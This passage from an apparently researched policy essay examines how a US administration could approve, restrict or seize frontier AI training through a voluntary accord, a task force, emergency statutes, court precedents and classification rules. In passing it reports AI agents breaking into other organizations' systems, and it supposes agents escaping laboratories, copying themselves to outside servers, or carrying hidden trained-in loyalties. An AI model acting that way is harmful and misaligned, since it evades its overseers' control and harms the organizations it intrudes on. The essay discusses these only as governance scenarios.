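Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains why it is not legally binding. It creates no legal duty or penalty, names no agency to supervise the companies, and sets up no certification. It also leaves open who the auditors are and what they must test, and Kumari's *US AI accord* notes that the government has appointed no common auditor. A company could hire a lenient evaluator and still keep its promise. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against companies that deceive the public, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have controls might face some legal risk, but the FTC could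 not make it adopt them.

The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the administration has changed direction since June, from government scrutiny of models to what Trump called "self-policing" (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026).

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

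The Force has no powers of its own because no statute created it, but several of its leaders have considerable powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate and sue companies, and Michael negotiates the Pentagon's AI contracts, so a company that turned down a suggestion from the Force would also be turning down these officials.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and asked Michael to set up a way to report incidents (Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). A wider report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due 120 days after the Force's creation, around the start of February 2027.

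On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of the companies, and the accord gained deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account, in which the companies agreed to the dates. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. Minimum internal standards are to follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of Transformer published the day after the meeting, reported that the Force had set the December deadline. Under either account, the accord gained a timetable within about two months without a new law. The White House has not announced any consequence for a company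 that misses a date.

### Flexible oversight or licensing without rules

Supporters of this approach can argue that the White House acts faster than Congress. In late November, Tam noted in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that several bipartisan proposals for mandatory testing and shutdown powers had yet to become law. Even if Congress passed the strongest bill before it, most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The White House restricted GPT-5.6 before its public release, in the same month that officials became alarmed about Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service thinks that early review may help agencies find vulnerabilities sooner. An informal request can also do less damage than a formal order. OpenAI kept its approved partners during the restriction, whereas the letter to Anthropic led the company to switch off two models for everyone.

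Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, agrees that private companies should not decide alone how to release models with national-security uses. But he objects that officials made critical decisions without a law or clear rules, and he warns Trump's supporters that they would like such discretion much less under a Democratic president.

Brad Carson, who heads a political group that campaigns for AI safety, described the Fable 5 episode as "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He supports the government's right to recall dangerous models, but wants it to use a transparent and fair procedure. The informal system falls well short of that. Its only planned threshold is classified, and in the summer it had none. Officials gave no public reasons for accepting or rejecting particular customers of GPT-5.6. An appeal also seems difficult, because a company that complies has formally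 made its own decision, leaving a court little to review. Legion, an Anthropic customer, at least had a government letter to challenge. A bank that officials kept off OpenAI's list while a competitor was on it would struggle to find a similar document. Favouritism could therefore help a developer's customers as well as the developer.

I don't think the need for speed excuses all of this. Congress's delay explains why the White House acted before it had rules, but not the secrecy afterwards. A president can publish criteria and written reasons as easily as he can sign an order, and can leave out classified details. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 could return within days* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both subject to the system, were also pushing for a review process defined by law.

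### Evidence of unequal treatment

In June, the administration sent Anthropic an order that threatened criminal penalties but sent OpenAI only a request, even though it considered their models similarly capable. Favoritism is not the only possible explanation. Fable 5 was already public, and Sacks claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix it, whereas OpenAI cooperated and had not yet released GPT-5.6. It is also unclear whether OpenAI benefited, since it still expected to wait weeks for full clearance of its model when Fable 5 was about to return to the public.

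Some officials' hostility towards Anthropic is better documented. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reports that Michael called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex" during the Pentagon dispute, seven months before Michael became a leader of the Force. Defense Secretary Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" in the spring. The Pentagon and the NSA had to sign off before Fable 5 could return, so a department that was fighting Anthropic in court had a say in whether the company could sell its main product. Judge Lin's finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism is the strongest evidence that the company's opinions affected its treatment, but the finding concerned the earlier ban and boycott, not access to models.

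Evidence of rewards for friendly companies is thinner. Google, OpenAI and xAI all benefited from signing deals with the Pentagon on the terms that Anthropic had rejected, but any buyer prefers suppliers who accept its terms. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, but the administration was working against state AI laws generally and would probably have opposed this one whoever had sued. The administration also drafted guidance to let agencies use Mythos while Anthropic was still officially a supply-chain risk, and invited Amodei to sign the accord with everyone else.

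This evidence suggests that Anthropic fared worse than its rivals, partly because of its disagreements with officials. It is unclear whether those disagreements influenced any particular decision about a model. Published criteria would let outsiders check whether similar models had received the same treatment.

### Whether any of this reaches training

No one has reported that the White House used these instruments to permit, refuse or delay a training run. The requests about Mythos and GPT-5.6 concerned who could use finished models. Hashim and his colleagues at Transformer likewise describe the administration's "current approach" as approval before release.

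Two of the texts touch on earlier stages. Under the June order, officials may learn of a model while it is still in development if the company chooses to ask about it. The accord covers monitoring during training, but the company does the monitoring, and its auditor reports to the company's board. If the incident-reporting system that Michael is designing covered incidents during training, such as an agent escaping its test environment, the government would hear about problems with a successor before it became a product.

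Informal requests have no such boundaries, so the White House could ask a company to postpone pretraining as easily as it asked OpenAI to restrict its customers. It could also ask a company to hurry. The Force's stated task is to keep America in the lead, and Trump has dismissed calls for caution, so a chief executive might face pressure to cut short a voluntary wait such as Anthropic's 14 days. Requests about computing power could also affect development. The request about Mythos reflected officials' concern about how Anthropic divided its computing power between the government and other customers, and any computing power set aside for the government is unavailable for experiments on the next model.

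Several of the accord's signatories have since said that voluntary promises are inadequate. Amodei wrote in his essay of 30 November that only a law could make every company comply, because one company breaking its promise would be enough to undo the others' commitments. Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026) reports that his plan would let an authority stop the training of models above certain thresholds if they lacked adequate safeguards, even if no imminent danger had been identified. Altman and Brockman wrote the same day that they wanted competition to continue, partly because they see it as a check on concentrated power. They also asked for common standards that would require a company to show it had the right safeguards before its models crossed the next capability threshold.

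OpenAI has proposed measuring such progress by tracking the perplexity of base models, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that has been pretrained but not yet adjusted further. Developers could calculate perplexity long before a release. The signatories could adopt the measure at one of their regular meetings without waiting for Congress, but a company that stopped reporting its figures would not be breaking the law.

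## Emergency powers and the seizure of private companies

If a company refuses an informal request, a president might declare a national emergency and issue an order. In September 2026, Trump said that existing laws, including the Defense Production Act, already let the government rein in dangerous AI. Experts warn that nobody has tested these tools on frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

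### How an emergency begins and ends

The US Constitution gives the president no general emergency power. Instead, Congress has written special powers into many separate statutes, and a declaration of emergency makes them available. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet by the government watchdog group POGO, counts more than 130 such powers.

Under the U.S. *National Emergencies Act* (1976), the president declares an emergency, sends the declaration to Congress at once and publishes it. The act does not define an emergency, and Congress does not vote beforehand. The president must name each statute he intends to use but can add more later by publishing another order.

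An emergency ends when the president declares it over, or on its anniversary if he has not published a notice renewing it. Congress can also end it by passing a joint resolution that becomes law. Each chamber must meet every six months to consider such a vote, and the National Emergencies Act gives committees 15 days to report a resolution and the full chamber three more to vote on it. Either chamber can change these deadlines because they count as internal rules. In March 2025 the House of Representatives decided that the remaining days of its session would not count toward the deadlines for resolutions against one of Trump's tariff emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* adds that the act does not explain how to calculate the deadlines.

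Under the 1976 act, both houses of Congress could originally end an emergency by simple majority, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress rewrote the emergency law to match in 1985. The president can now veto a resolution ending his own emergency, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, counts this among the changes after *Chadha* that moved significant power to the executive.

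In 2019, both houses of Congress voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. In the House, 248 members voted to override the veto, short of the 286 needed for a two-thirds majority. Later that year, *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) described a Senate bill under which an emergency would expire after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill did not become law. POGO counted more than 40 emergencies still in force in 2024, the oldest from 1979.

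### Freezing a laboratory's property

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) more than any other emergency statute, mostly for sanctions. It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then regulate, prohibit, compel or cancel dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and can freeze such property during an investigation.

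Frontier developers have foreign investors and customers, so a president could claim that foreigners have an interest in much of what they own and that emergency powers therefore cover it. Courts have read the word "interest" broadly. After the attacks of September 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, and a federal appeals court upheld the freeze because foreigners benefited from the money. A similar freeze on a laboratory would make it illegal for Americans to do business with it without a licence. The laboratory could not pay for electricity, chips or staff, and training would soon stop even if the order never mentioned it. The Treasury could then license particular activities on conditions, which would amount to approval authority over everything the company did.

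The wording of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) limits this power. Chinese theft of model weights would count as a foreign threat, but an accident inside a Californian laboratory probably would not. Foreign shareholders own shares in a company, not its data centres, so a company with a few foreign investors is in a stronger position than a charity that sends its money abroad. The president can freeze property under IEEPA but cannot take it over, except that during armed hostilities he can confiscate the property of foreign attackers. IEEPA also protects personal communications and "informational materials", and federal judges relied on those protections in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

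In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models useful for cyberattacks. The rule would not have required anyone to get permission for a training run.

### The emergency-tariff ruling

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided 6–3 on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). Trump had relied on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that regulating something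 does not ordinarily include taxing it, and that Congress names tariffs explicitly when it delegates the power to impose them.

The ruling limits emergency control of AI less than it might seem to. A president could not use IEEPA to charge a fee for training runs, since that would be a tax. But the majority treated "prevent or prohibit" as real powers, and refusing to allow a run is a prohibition. The Court also did not decide whether judges may question a president's finding that an emergency exists. The government argued that they may not.

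Another part of Roberts's opinion would help a laboratory more. There he applies the major questions doctrine, under which courts refuse to find vast powers in vague wording, and rejects any exception for emergency statutes. He considered it significant that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in nearly 50 years. Stopping an American company's research because foreigners own some of its shares would be just as new. However, only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined this part of the opinion. The three other justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case.

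Trump imposed the first of these tariffs in February 2025, and they had been in force for about a year when the Court ruled. An AI developer that waited that long for a ruling on a frozen training run would fall several model generations behind its rivals, even if it won.

### Closing communications facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is sometimes called an internet kill switch. It lets the president close radio stations or hand them to a government department in any national emergency he proclaims. He can control communication by wire, including cables, only if he proclaims a state or threat of war. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and no president has used it against the internet.

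A computing cluster consists of thousands of chips connected by cables in one or more buildings, with links to the outside world. If the president closed the outside links, customers would lose the model and escaped agents could no longer use the company's servers. Training could continue unless the developer had spread the run over several sites. To control the chips themselves, the government would have to argue that they are part of a communications facility. The statute gives this argument some support because it defines wire communication to include facilities and apparatus "incidental to" transmission. That definition fits chips that answer customers' questions better than chips that train a new model, because training is mainly calculation.

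Under the same section, the president can put a closed facility under a department's control, with compensation to its owner. This is closer to a power to run a laboratory than anything in IEEPA, but it applies only during a threat of war, which the president himself proclaims. Congress can end the power over wires early under the section by a resolution that does not go to the president, but that provision is probably invalid after *Chadha*.

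### Controlling the power supply

Frontier clusters use as much electricity as a city, so control of the grid gives some control over training. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order companies to generate or deliver electricity during a shortage, without a hearing or a presidential declaration of emergency. In 2025 the Energy Department used the section to keep coal plants running past their retirement dates. The text is about supplying power and does not mention cutting off a customer, so it would be more useful to a president who wanted to speed up a training run by sending scarce power to it than to one who wanted to stop it.

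Another section, 215A, covers attacks on the grid. Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the secretary can give orders to owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure. Each order lasts at most 15 days, though the secretary can renew it. If AI agents attacked the power system, the secretary could probably order the operator of the cluster running them to disconnect it. But the orders must protect the grid, so the secretary could not properly issue one because the operator's next model seemed dangerous in some other way.

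A newer power comes from the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an order of 26 August that relies on IEEPA. It says the growth of AI and data centres has increased the harm an attack on the grid would do. The energy secretary can block purchases of foreign-made grid equipment linked to hostile governments, and can order owners to isolate, replace or disconnect equipment already installed. The list includes backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies, which data centres also use. But it covers items used in substations, control rooms and power stations, and the order does not settle whether a data centre's own units count. This may matter most to developers that build power plants beside their clusters. Rules to implement the order are due by 24 December.

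Before ordering a disconnection, the secretary must consider whether secure replacements are available and whether essential services would continue. Even a complete loss of power would only delay a training run, because developers save copies of a model as it trains and can resume from the latest one when power returns or at another site.

### The steel mills and an imagined seizure

None of these statutes clearly lets a president take over an AI laboratory and run it, but a president might claim that the Constitution does. The leading case on that claim is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

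In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. On 8 April President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, because the army needed steel for weapons. Truman told Congress, which neither approved nor stopped the seizure. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power must come from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither supported this order. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize companies in labour disputes and had decided against it. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property at the time, but the government's lawyers called that procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

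Judges now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

- When the president acts with the authorization of Congress, express or implied, his power is at its greatest.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events.
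- When the president acts against the will of Congress, express or implied, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him alone.

Suppose AI agents escape from a laboratory and a president orders the commerce secretary to take possession of its data centres and model weights, and to carry out its next training run under government supervision. The government would need a statute to defend the order under Jackson's first category. It might cite a provision of the Selective Service Act of 1948, still in force, that lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a military order for "articles or materials". The laboratory would reply that a trained model is neither, and that Congress had not authorized the purchase of one.

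The government would otherwise argue that the seizure falls in the second category because Congress has passed no law about AI laboratories. The laboratory would argue that it falls in the third. Congress let the DPA's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and the emergency powers it has kept allow freezes, closures and temporary orders within limits that this seizure would exceed. Jackson placed Truman's order in the third category for a similar reason, because Congress had already provided other ways to seize property. He also rejected the idea that the president's command of the armed forces extends to domestic industry.

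An AI laboratory that challenged a seizure in court would probably win, though its case would be weaker than the steel companies' case against Truman in one respect. In 1947 Congress considered the exact power Truman later claimed and refused to grant it. Congress has never voted on a power to seize AI laboratories, and letting an old power lapse is weaker evidence of its wishes than a refusal.

A company's victory in court might also come too late. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days after Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills, and the government held them for nearly all of that time because higher courts suspended the first ruling against him. Truman could return the mills much as he had found them. In 55 days, a government that seized an AI laboratory could copy its model weights and use its AI agents to develop a successor, and a court order to return the laboratory would not undo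 either.

### Seizures that Congress had authorized

Earlier presidents seized private companies lawfully because Congress had given them the power. When freight trains jammed the eastern railways in December 1917, Woodrow Wilson took over the whole network under a 1916 law that let the president control transport systems in wartime. Within three months Congress passed a second law that fixed the owners' compensation and limited how long federal control could last after the war. The owners got their railways back in March 1920.

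The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the president seize plants where strikes threatened production. Franklin Roosevelt used it in 1944 against Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer, and soldiers carried its chairman out of his office. The company argued that a shop was not a plant engaged in production. A trial judge agreed, but an appeals court sided with the government. A similar question would arise with an AI laboratory, so even an explicit seizure statute might not settle whether a president could seize one unless Congress had written it with laboratories in mind.

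### Whether emergencies damage democracies

In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney (2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

Lührmann and Rooney explain their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured democracy with data from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that collects the judgements of more than 3,000 experts on individual countries. The data include 54 cases in which a democracy declined substantially or collapsed. Lührmann and Rooney compared periods with and without an emergency, accounting for other influences such as economic development and inequality. When a significant decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy went on to collapse in 86% of cases.

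The 75% is a relative increase in a small risk. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, a state of emergency would raise that to 3.5%. The figure also depends on how the researchers set up the analysis. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, put the increase at 59%.

Neither version proves that emergencies cause the decline. A coup attempt or a wave of terrorism can prompt a government to declare an emergency and also weaken democracy directly. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy may declare an emergency to help him do it. The 2019 version calls emergencies a possible symptom of a seriously ill democracy and says they may also speed up its decay. The data can't support a much stronger claim.

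Leaders can use emergencies to expand their power. After a failed coup in 2016, Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, gained the power to issue decrees with the force of law. Good Authority reports that his government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* examined Turkey, Hungary, India, Venezuela and South Korea, and found that emergencies sped up the decline of democracy. Hungary's government has used emergencies over migration, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine to take powers that had nothing to do with those crises. But the institute chose only countries where democracy had declined, and it acknowledges that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

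van Lit, a Dutch political scientist, tried to correct for that kind of selection by matching countries that became more autocratic with similar countries that did not. He found that lower political polarization reduced the odds of decline, whereas no single formal institution did. Better emergency laws may therefore protect a deeply divided country less than their authors hope. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, also doubts that emergency powers are the main danger after an attack. It tentatively finds that terrorism is more likely to harm democracy through the growth of a repressive state apparatus and through populist politics. After an AI disaster, a permanent agency that monitored every developer might then matter more than the emergency declaration that led to it.

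This evidence is an imperfect guide to the United States. Most American emergencies are long-running sanctions programmes that few citizens notice, and none gives the president Erdoğan's power to make law by decree. An emergency order that froze or closed an AI laboratory would go much further than most of them.

### When the emergency is real

The main argument for emergency powers is that some AI emergencies would be real and could develop within hours. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have already broken into other organizations' systems. An agent that copied itself to outside servers could spread before Congress held a hearing, and nobody can recall stolen weights. The company might be slow to notice the problem or play it down to protect its business. A president can give an order the same day. If no statute fits, he will probably stretch the nearest one or act without any, so denying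 him a suitable power does not ensure that he will stay within the law.

The need for speed is a strong argument for an order to stop. It is a much weaker argument for a seizure, because taking over a laboratory and training its next model takes months, which leaves Congress time to vote. It also does not explain why an emergency should continue for years without approval. The 15-day limit on grid orders shows that Congress can write an emergency power that is both fast and short. A similar power over AI could let the president halt a training run or disconnect a cluster for a few weeks, and require a vote to extend the order.

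Jackson considered the same argument in the steel case. He had prosecuted Nazi leaders at Nuremberg, and he pointed out that Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend basic rights in an emergency, and that governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years before Hitler made the suspension permanent. He added that emergency powers tend to "kindle emergencies", and he thought a free country could have them only if someone other than the executive controlled their use. In an AI emergency, Congress or a court would have to judge the danger from evidence held mostly by the company and the security agencies.

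## Secrecy and who would know what had been approved

Congress or a court can judge an AI emergency only if it can see the evidence. When the evidence is classified, the executive branch largely decides who sees it. The same rules could hide an ordinary decision to let a company train a successor to its AI system.

### What officials may classify

President Obama set the current rules in an executive order of December 2009, the White House's *Classified National Security Information*. The president, the vice president and agency heads whom the president designates may classify information, and they can delegate the power in writing to other officials. An official may classify something only if:

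- it falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems or scientific and technological matters relating to national security;
- the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause;
- the government owns it, controls it, or had it "produced by or for" the government.

Research on frontier AI would probably meet the first two conditions. But because of the third, no official can use this order to classify a company's work on a model it trains with its own money and staff, however dangerous the model might be.

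The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, but it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. People who already have access to a secret may challenge its classification and appeal to a panel of officials, but the president can overrule the panel, and any president can rewrite the order.

### How a private training run could become secret

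A contract is the simplest way to meet the third condition. If the Pentagon paid a developer to train a successor, the developer would be producing information for the government, and the contract could specify which parts were secret. Federal grants give officials less control. A grantee that produces something it believes needs classifying must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Officials may not classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security.

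Buying shares would not be enough by itself, because a government that owned 5% of OpenAI would not own any of the company's information. Full nationalization would transfer the information. A golden share with a veto over training runs is a harder case, because the government might argue that it controlled any run it could forbid, and the order does not define control.

Officials could also hide the reasons for an approval even if the run were public knowledge. Test results that government staff produce are government information from the start, and the June order already calls for a classified benchmark.

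Secrecy might then pass from one model to the next. Anyone who restates classified information in a new document must mark that document as classified too. If a classified model wrote code for a developer's next commercial model, officials might claim that the code, and perhaps the new model, contained secrets. It is an open question whether the rule applies to weights, which people cannot read as statements.

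Two statutes can impose secrecy on private work done without a government contract. One is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which requires the patent office to keep a patent application secret whenever the head of an interested agency thinks publication would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. *Your patent sucks*, by the patent attorney Hansen (2026), gives a newer figure of 6,543 and reports 18 orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. Most orders apply to government inventors and contractors, according to the law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026). An AI developer can avoid the act by not applying for a patent.

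The Atomic Energy Act goes further by making certain information about nuclear weapons, called "restricted data," secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* warns that the act may already cover AI models that contain such information. The government has rarely used the act against private work, though officials quoted by the Federation of American Scientists recall a few cases involving laser technology.

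Congress could pass a similar law for AI research. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, but they expect such a law to count as a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Courts rarely accept those under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the nuclear rule is constitutional. It might have done so after the government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

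### Clearances and special access programmes

Anyone who works on a classified run needs a security clearance. The government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, so a laboratory would lose most of its foreign researchers, including permanent residents, even though export rules do not restrict them. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges seldom question the reasons for a refusal. In 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms he regarded as opponents. District judges struck down the orders against four of the firms, but a researcher who lost a clearance after objecting to a training run would have a much weaker case.

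The company also needs a clearance for its premises. Anthropic's took 18 months, and several generations of models now appear in less time than that. Officials can therefore stop a classified run by withholding clearance from the building or the staff, a form of approval authority that is not in any AI statute.

A special access programme is a classified programme with extra limits on who may know about it. Only the president and the heads or principal deputies of a few departments can create one. They must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary secrecy is not enough, and they must keep the number of people with access "reasonably small". The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, normally has access to these programmes, but for the most sensitive ones an agency head can limit that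 access to the office's director.

With so few people able to examine a model, someone could more easily train hidden loyalties into it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for staff on a state AI project, modelled partly on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical objections and a surrogate can speak for an employee who wants to stay anonymous. Legal protection for people who use such channels is untested. Federal law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger" to the public, but a researcher worried about a successor model might struggle to show that the danger was specific. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

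### What Congress and the courts would see

The Defense Department must report its special access programmes to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. If the full report would harm national security, the defence secretary can waive it and brief only the chair and senior minority member of each committee, usually eight of the 535 members of Congress. The president can also limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight members, namely the party leaders of both houses and the chairs and senior minority members of the two intelligence committees.

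Those who are briefed can do little with what they learn. After Senator Jay Rockefeller was briefed on the Bush administration's warrantless surveillance in 2003, he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney", and that he could not evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff. A senator judging a safety case for a self-improving system without an expert would be in a worse position.

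The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence in court if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court established its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber carrying secret equipment had crashed, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Court let the air force withhold the accident report, and no judge read it. The report, declassified decades later, described maintenance failures and revealed little about the equipment.

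The privilege can also end a company's case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the navy had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, and the contractors blamed the government for withholding what it knew about stealth. The Supreme Court held that neither side could win if the dispute could not be decided without revealing secrets, and left both where they had been before the lawsuit. If officials refused to approve a developer's classified run and the court took the same approach, the refusal would stand.

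### Who would still know

Today's training runs are open only in that the government does not make it a crime to talk about them. Developers keep many details to themselves, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence. Even so, oversight in 2026 relied heavily on unclassified information. Reporters obtained Altman's memo about GPT-5.6, members of Congress questioned the suspension of Fable 5, and a customer sued over the suspension. The table compares an open run with a classified one.

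| | Open run | Run under a classified contract | Special access programme with a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Any of 535 members can learn of it and speak about it | Mainly the committees that oversee the agency | Usually eight members |
| Judges | Any judge with a case, who sees the company's records | The same, but the government can withhold evidence | Probably none, since few people would know enough to sue |
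| Company directors | The whole board | Directors with clearances | The few whom officials admit |
| Staff | Potentially thousands, who risk their jobs if they leak | Cleared staff, who risk prison | A short list of names |
| Press | Announcements, leaks and court records | Contract notices and leaks | Leaks |

The board of a cleared company can formally exclude directors from classified matters if they lack clearances. Such exclusions would weaken the board committees promised in the White House accord, because a committee member might not know what the company was training.

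Reporters could request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts material that officials have properly classified under the 2009 order, according to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*. Courts can review whether a classification was proper, though they usually defer to the agency.

### The case for secrecy

The main reason to classify successor training is to protect it from thieves and spies. War on the Rocks (2025) calls security at the leading laboratories "swiss cheese". It relies on a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that claimed Chinese spies had penetrated every frontier laboratory, so it is not independent evidence of such spying. According to the same report, attackers could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000.

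Algorithms may need secrecy even more than weights do. Barnett and Scher argue that secret algorithmic improvements could let others train powerful models with far fewer resources, and that protecting them is probably more neglected than protecting weights. RAND (2026) has extended its own security framework from weights to algorithms. A researcher can memorize a good idea and explain it to a new employer in an afternoon, which is not possible with files as large as weights. Companies rely on confidentiality agreements and lawsuits to prevent this. Classification adds background checks, criminal penalties and strict limits on who learns what. As AI agents find more of these improvements, each record of successor training would contain more worth stealing.

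Secrecy can also keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. A test report that explains how a model helped design a pathogen, or how its safeguards failed, could help an attacker. If a rival government learned that the United States had approved the training of a much stronger successor, it might speed up its own work or try to sabotage the run. It might also conclude from a refusal that it had time to catch up.

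The arguments for secrecy are strong for weights, algorithms and test methods, but weaker for the existence of a run, because a cluster that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide from a foreign intelligence service. During the Second World War, Soviet spies were reporting on the atomic bomb project, while officials briefed only seven leaders of Congress on it in 1944. The Congressional Research Service also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

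### Publishing the decision but not the details

A compromise would keep the technical details secret but publish the fact that officials had considered a run, the criteria they applied and the result. A Semafor columnist made part of the case for this in August 2026, arguing that governments do not use secret methods to approve drugs or test car safety, and that a wholly secret review of AI models does not inspire confidence. The comparison has limits, since technical details from an AI review could help someone attack a computer network, which is not a risk with a published drug trial.

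Announcing that a run is under review would do little harm, for the reason given above. Publishing the criteria also seems safe if the test questions stay secret, so that developers can't train their models to pass. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, and publishing that number does not expose any plant's security plan.

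Publishing approval decisions is difficult because there are only a few frontier developers, so even an unexplained refusal would suggest that a particular company had built something alarming. Officials could delay the notice by a few weeks, or give a broad reason such as cyber risk without describing the evidence. A longer delay would defeat the purpose of publishing, because the company might have finished its next model before the public learned about the last decision.

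Annual statistics would be safer but would reveal too little. The patent office's figures show that new secrecy orders rose from 125 in fiscal 2023 to 356 in 2024, but not why. In a more serious example, from surveillance law, the government reported about 200 court orders for business records in 2012, and nobody could tell from that number that some of them covered the phone calls of millions of Americans. The count was accurate, but the court's interpretation of the law was secret, and the public learned what the orders covered in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

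Congress responded in 2015 by requiring the government to review the surveillance court's important opinions for release. The government also still publishes figures, and ExecutiveGov describes a recent report that listed three orders under the main foreign-surveillance programme. An approval authority could likewise publish its decisions and how it interprets each criterion.

Someone outside the executive branch would also have to compare the public notice with the secret file, because officials could describe a reckless approval in reassuring terms. The 2015 law lets the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue points that the government's lawyers might not raise. Similar lawyers could examine the evidence for a training run, but they would need security clearances from the executive branch.

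## How China, the European Union and the United Kingdom hold this power

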